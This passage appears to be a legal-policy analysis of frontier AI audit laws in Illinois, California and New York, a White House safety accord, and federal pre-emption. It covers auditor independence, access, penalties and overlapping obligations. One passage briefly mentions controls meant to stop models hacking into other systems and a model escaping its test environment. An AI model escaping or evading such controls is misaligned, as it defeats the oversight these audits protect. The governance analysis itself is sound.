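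After the amendments, TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". How subjective those determinations are depends largely on the wording of the framework, which the companies choose. An auditor needs far less judgment to check a promise to catch 95% of attacks than to check a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. As in California's rule for IVOs, the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's results.

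For other conflicts, Illinois relies mainly on disclosure. In the 2029 example, an engineer left a developer in October 2028 after running the safety tests now under audit. AB 1405 would keep the engineer off the audit for a year. Under SB 315, the engineer could apparently join in March if the report disclosed the conflict. SB 315 also does not expressly ban auditors from reviewing their own work or negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit, although the word "independent" might exclude extreme cases.

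The right of access is a clear improvement on AB 1405. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, along with other materials the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes or making copies. "Materials" most naturally means documents and records, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a suspicious test might have trouble insisting on access to the model itself.

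### Publication and penalties

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. Unlike in California, a developer in Illinois therefore can't keep an unfavorable report private.

However, the developer makes the redactions. It must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows, but the copy that officials can request may also be redacted. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General obtain the full report. But Illinois legislators exempted any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests they expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena.

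The 30 days start at delivery, so a developer that dislikes a draft can argue with its auditor first. The lead auditor must certify the results, but SB 315 sets no penalty for an auditor who gives in to the developer. The law also does not protect an outside auditor who reports a developer to the state. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's rules.

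If a developer skipped its audits in 2028 and 2029, and a court counted each missed audit as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. A thorough audit could cost more than that, so the penalty alone might not persuade a company to undergo one if it feared the results. But the violation would be easy to see, because no report would appear on the company's website.

Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, SB 315, unlike SB 53, expressly bars private lawsuits for violations. The published reports could still matter in other cases. A large developer will probably use the same framework in both states, so an Illinois auditor's report that the developer did not follow it would also give California's Attorney General evidence of an SB 53 violation. SB 315 may do more to expose such violations than either of California's auditor laws.

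OpenAI and Anthropic backed SB 315, according to MLex. Their support means more than it did for the California laws, because Illinois will require them to pay for audits and publish the results.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's frontier model law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and does not require audits. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

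Accounts differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the law signed that December required a yearly independent audit, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says later amendments removed it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier round of amendments did so. Cooley and MultiState agree that the final law doesn't require audits. Instead, as in California, large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

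Because of the omission, Illinois's law differs from California's and New York's. CNHI quoted a critic of SB 315 who said that three states were supposed to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier AI legislation. The difference is fairly small, since the Illinois auditor mostly checks conduct that California's SB 53 already requires.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of oversight:

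- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent board committee that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

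The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, but an auditor under the accord would have good reason to ask about a model that escaped without hurting anyone, or about how well a test environment is isolated.

The accord had no deadlines, but after a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that by December 31, 2026, each of the six companies would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits have no deadline.

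The companies must hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure the companies against. The auditors could also help write the standards or design the controls they are supposed to judge. AB 1405 would bar a firm from auditing its own design, but it doesn't apply to work that only checks a voluntary promise.

The kind of work the companies are buying is also unclear. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which sounds like continuous model testing. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work, which is closer to an ordinary audit. A company could cover both by hiring an auditor for its procedures and an evaluator for its models, but it has promised to hire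 only one.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI assurance services and could benefit from stricter auditor qualifications. California's planned IVO system would partly answer it, but the companies have to hire their auditors before the system exists.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. A company's promise could still become legally enforceable in California. If the company included the accord's catastrophic-risk controls in its published framework, SB 53 would require it to follow them, and an audit of those controls would be a covered AI audit. If the company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls, the Attorney General could sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

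### Reusing one audit

By 2028 the same developer could have an auditor under the accord, a compulsory audit in Illinois and a voluntary audit of its compliance with SB 53. One audit firm could collect much of the evidence once and use it for all three, but getting one audit to count legally as another is harder.

In the text on GovBuddy, SB 813's provision on reusing audits helps applicants for IVO status rather than developers, so it doesn't do this. An audit firm might submit an Illinois report to show the quality of its work. The state must also align the IVO criteria with existing standards, and it could use that duty to ensure that every IVO meets Illinois's competence test.

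Illinois accepts only federal substitutes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits. A California audit can't qualify by itself, however strict it is. The accord is also a poor candidate because it is voluntary and lacks Illinois's detailed audit rules. Requiring an equivalent audit would stop a developer from using a weaker federal reporting rule to avoid outside checks in Illinois. SB 53 has no such condition because it lets a federal rule replace only its incident reporting.

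A developer could still commission one audit that met both Illinois's rules and AB 1405's. The auditor would follow the stricter rule on each point, such as California's waiting period for former employees and Illinois's right of access. Keeping documents would be harder, because SB 315, like SB 1119, lets the developer forbid the copies an auditor needs to keep records for ten years under AB 1405. The contract would therefore need to allow copies, perhaps in secure storage. The auditor would also have to check small differences in the underlying duties, such as Illinois's requirement that developers publish certain summaries in a machine-readable format.

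#### Whether "state law" includes Illinois law

An Illinois statute probably can't by itself make an audit a covered AI audit under California law. California's definition depends on controls "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 813 doesn't define "state law", but a California statute that uses the term without qualification usually means California law, and AB 1405 has auditors list the California laws they audit under. However, SB 813 also lets an IVO make redactions to comply with "any federal or state law", which could sensibly include another state's law.

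An auditor hired only for Illinois compliance may still have to register in California. Suppose a San Francisco developer hires a firm in 2029 to check its framework under Illinois's SB 315. The developer needs the same release approvals and test procedures to comply with California's SB 53. Even if the contract mentions only the Illinois purpose, the firm would be assessing controls that California law requires. On a literal reading, that is a covered AI audit, so the firm must register.

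AB 1405 has a saving clause for earlier audit requirements, but its cutoff date is unclear. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, after AB 1405 takes effect but before registration becomes compulsory. A firm could argue that it is exempt because Illinois's law is "another statute" and the later date is the cutoff. Both points are uncertain, so most firms that audit Californian developers for Illinois would be safer registering.

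### Federal pre-emption

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would set federal requirements for transparency and third-party audits. It would also pre-empt, or override, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning frontier risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. The bill had not advanced by September 10, according to MLex. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. DLA Piper describes another proposal, a discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the IVOs that large developers hire.

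As MLex describes it, the FRONTIER Act threatens SB 53 much more than it does the auditor laws. SB 53 requires developers to produce frameworks, model reports and incident reports, all in areas the Act covers. SB 315's audit would be at risk for the same reason. AB 1405 places its duties on auditors, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything, so both could probably survive.

This result could change depending on what "new" means. If it means duties that go beyond the federal ones, the bill could remove large parts of SB 53. If it means duties that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 and SB 315 might remain while Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would not. Unless Congress is clearer, developers and auditors could spend years in court over which rules apply.

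Losing SB 53 would also narrow the scope of the auditor laws, even if their text stayed the same. A developer's controls against biological weapons risk might no longer be "necessary for compliance with state law", so anyone could audit them without registering. Registered auditors could still check compliance with state rules on chatbots, automated decisions and other subjects, and IVOs could still assess catastrophic risk for developers that volunteered.

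In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws itself, so judges would decide the challenges. A claim that California is burdening interstate commerce would fit SB 53 better than AB 1405, since states have long regulated who may sell professional services. The White House accord doesn't override any of these laws, so a developer that hires an auditor under it by December 31 will still have to obey SB 53 and, from 2028, undergo Illinois's audit.
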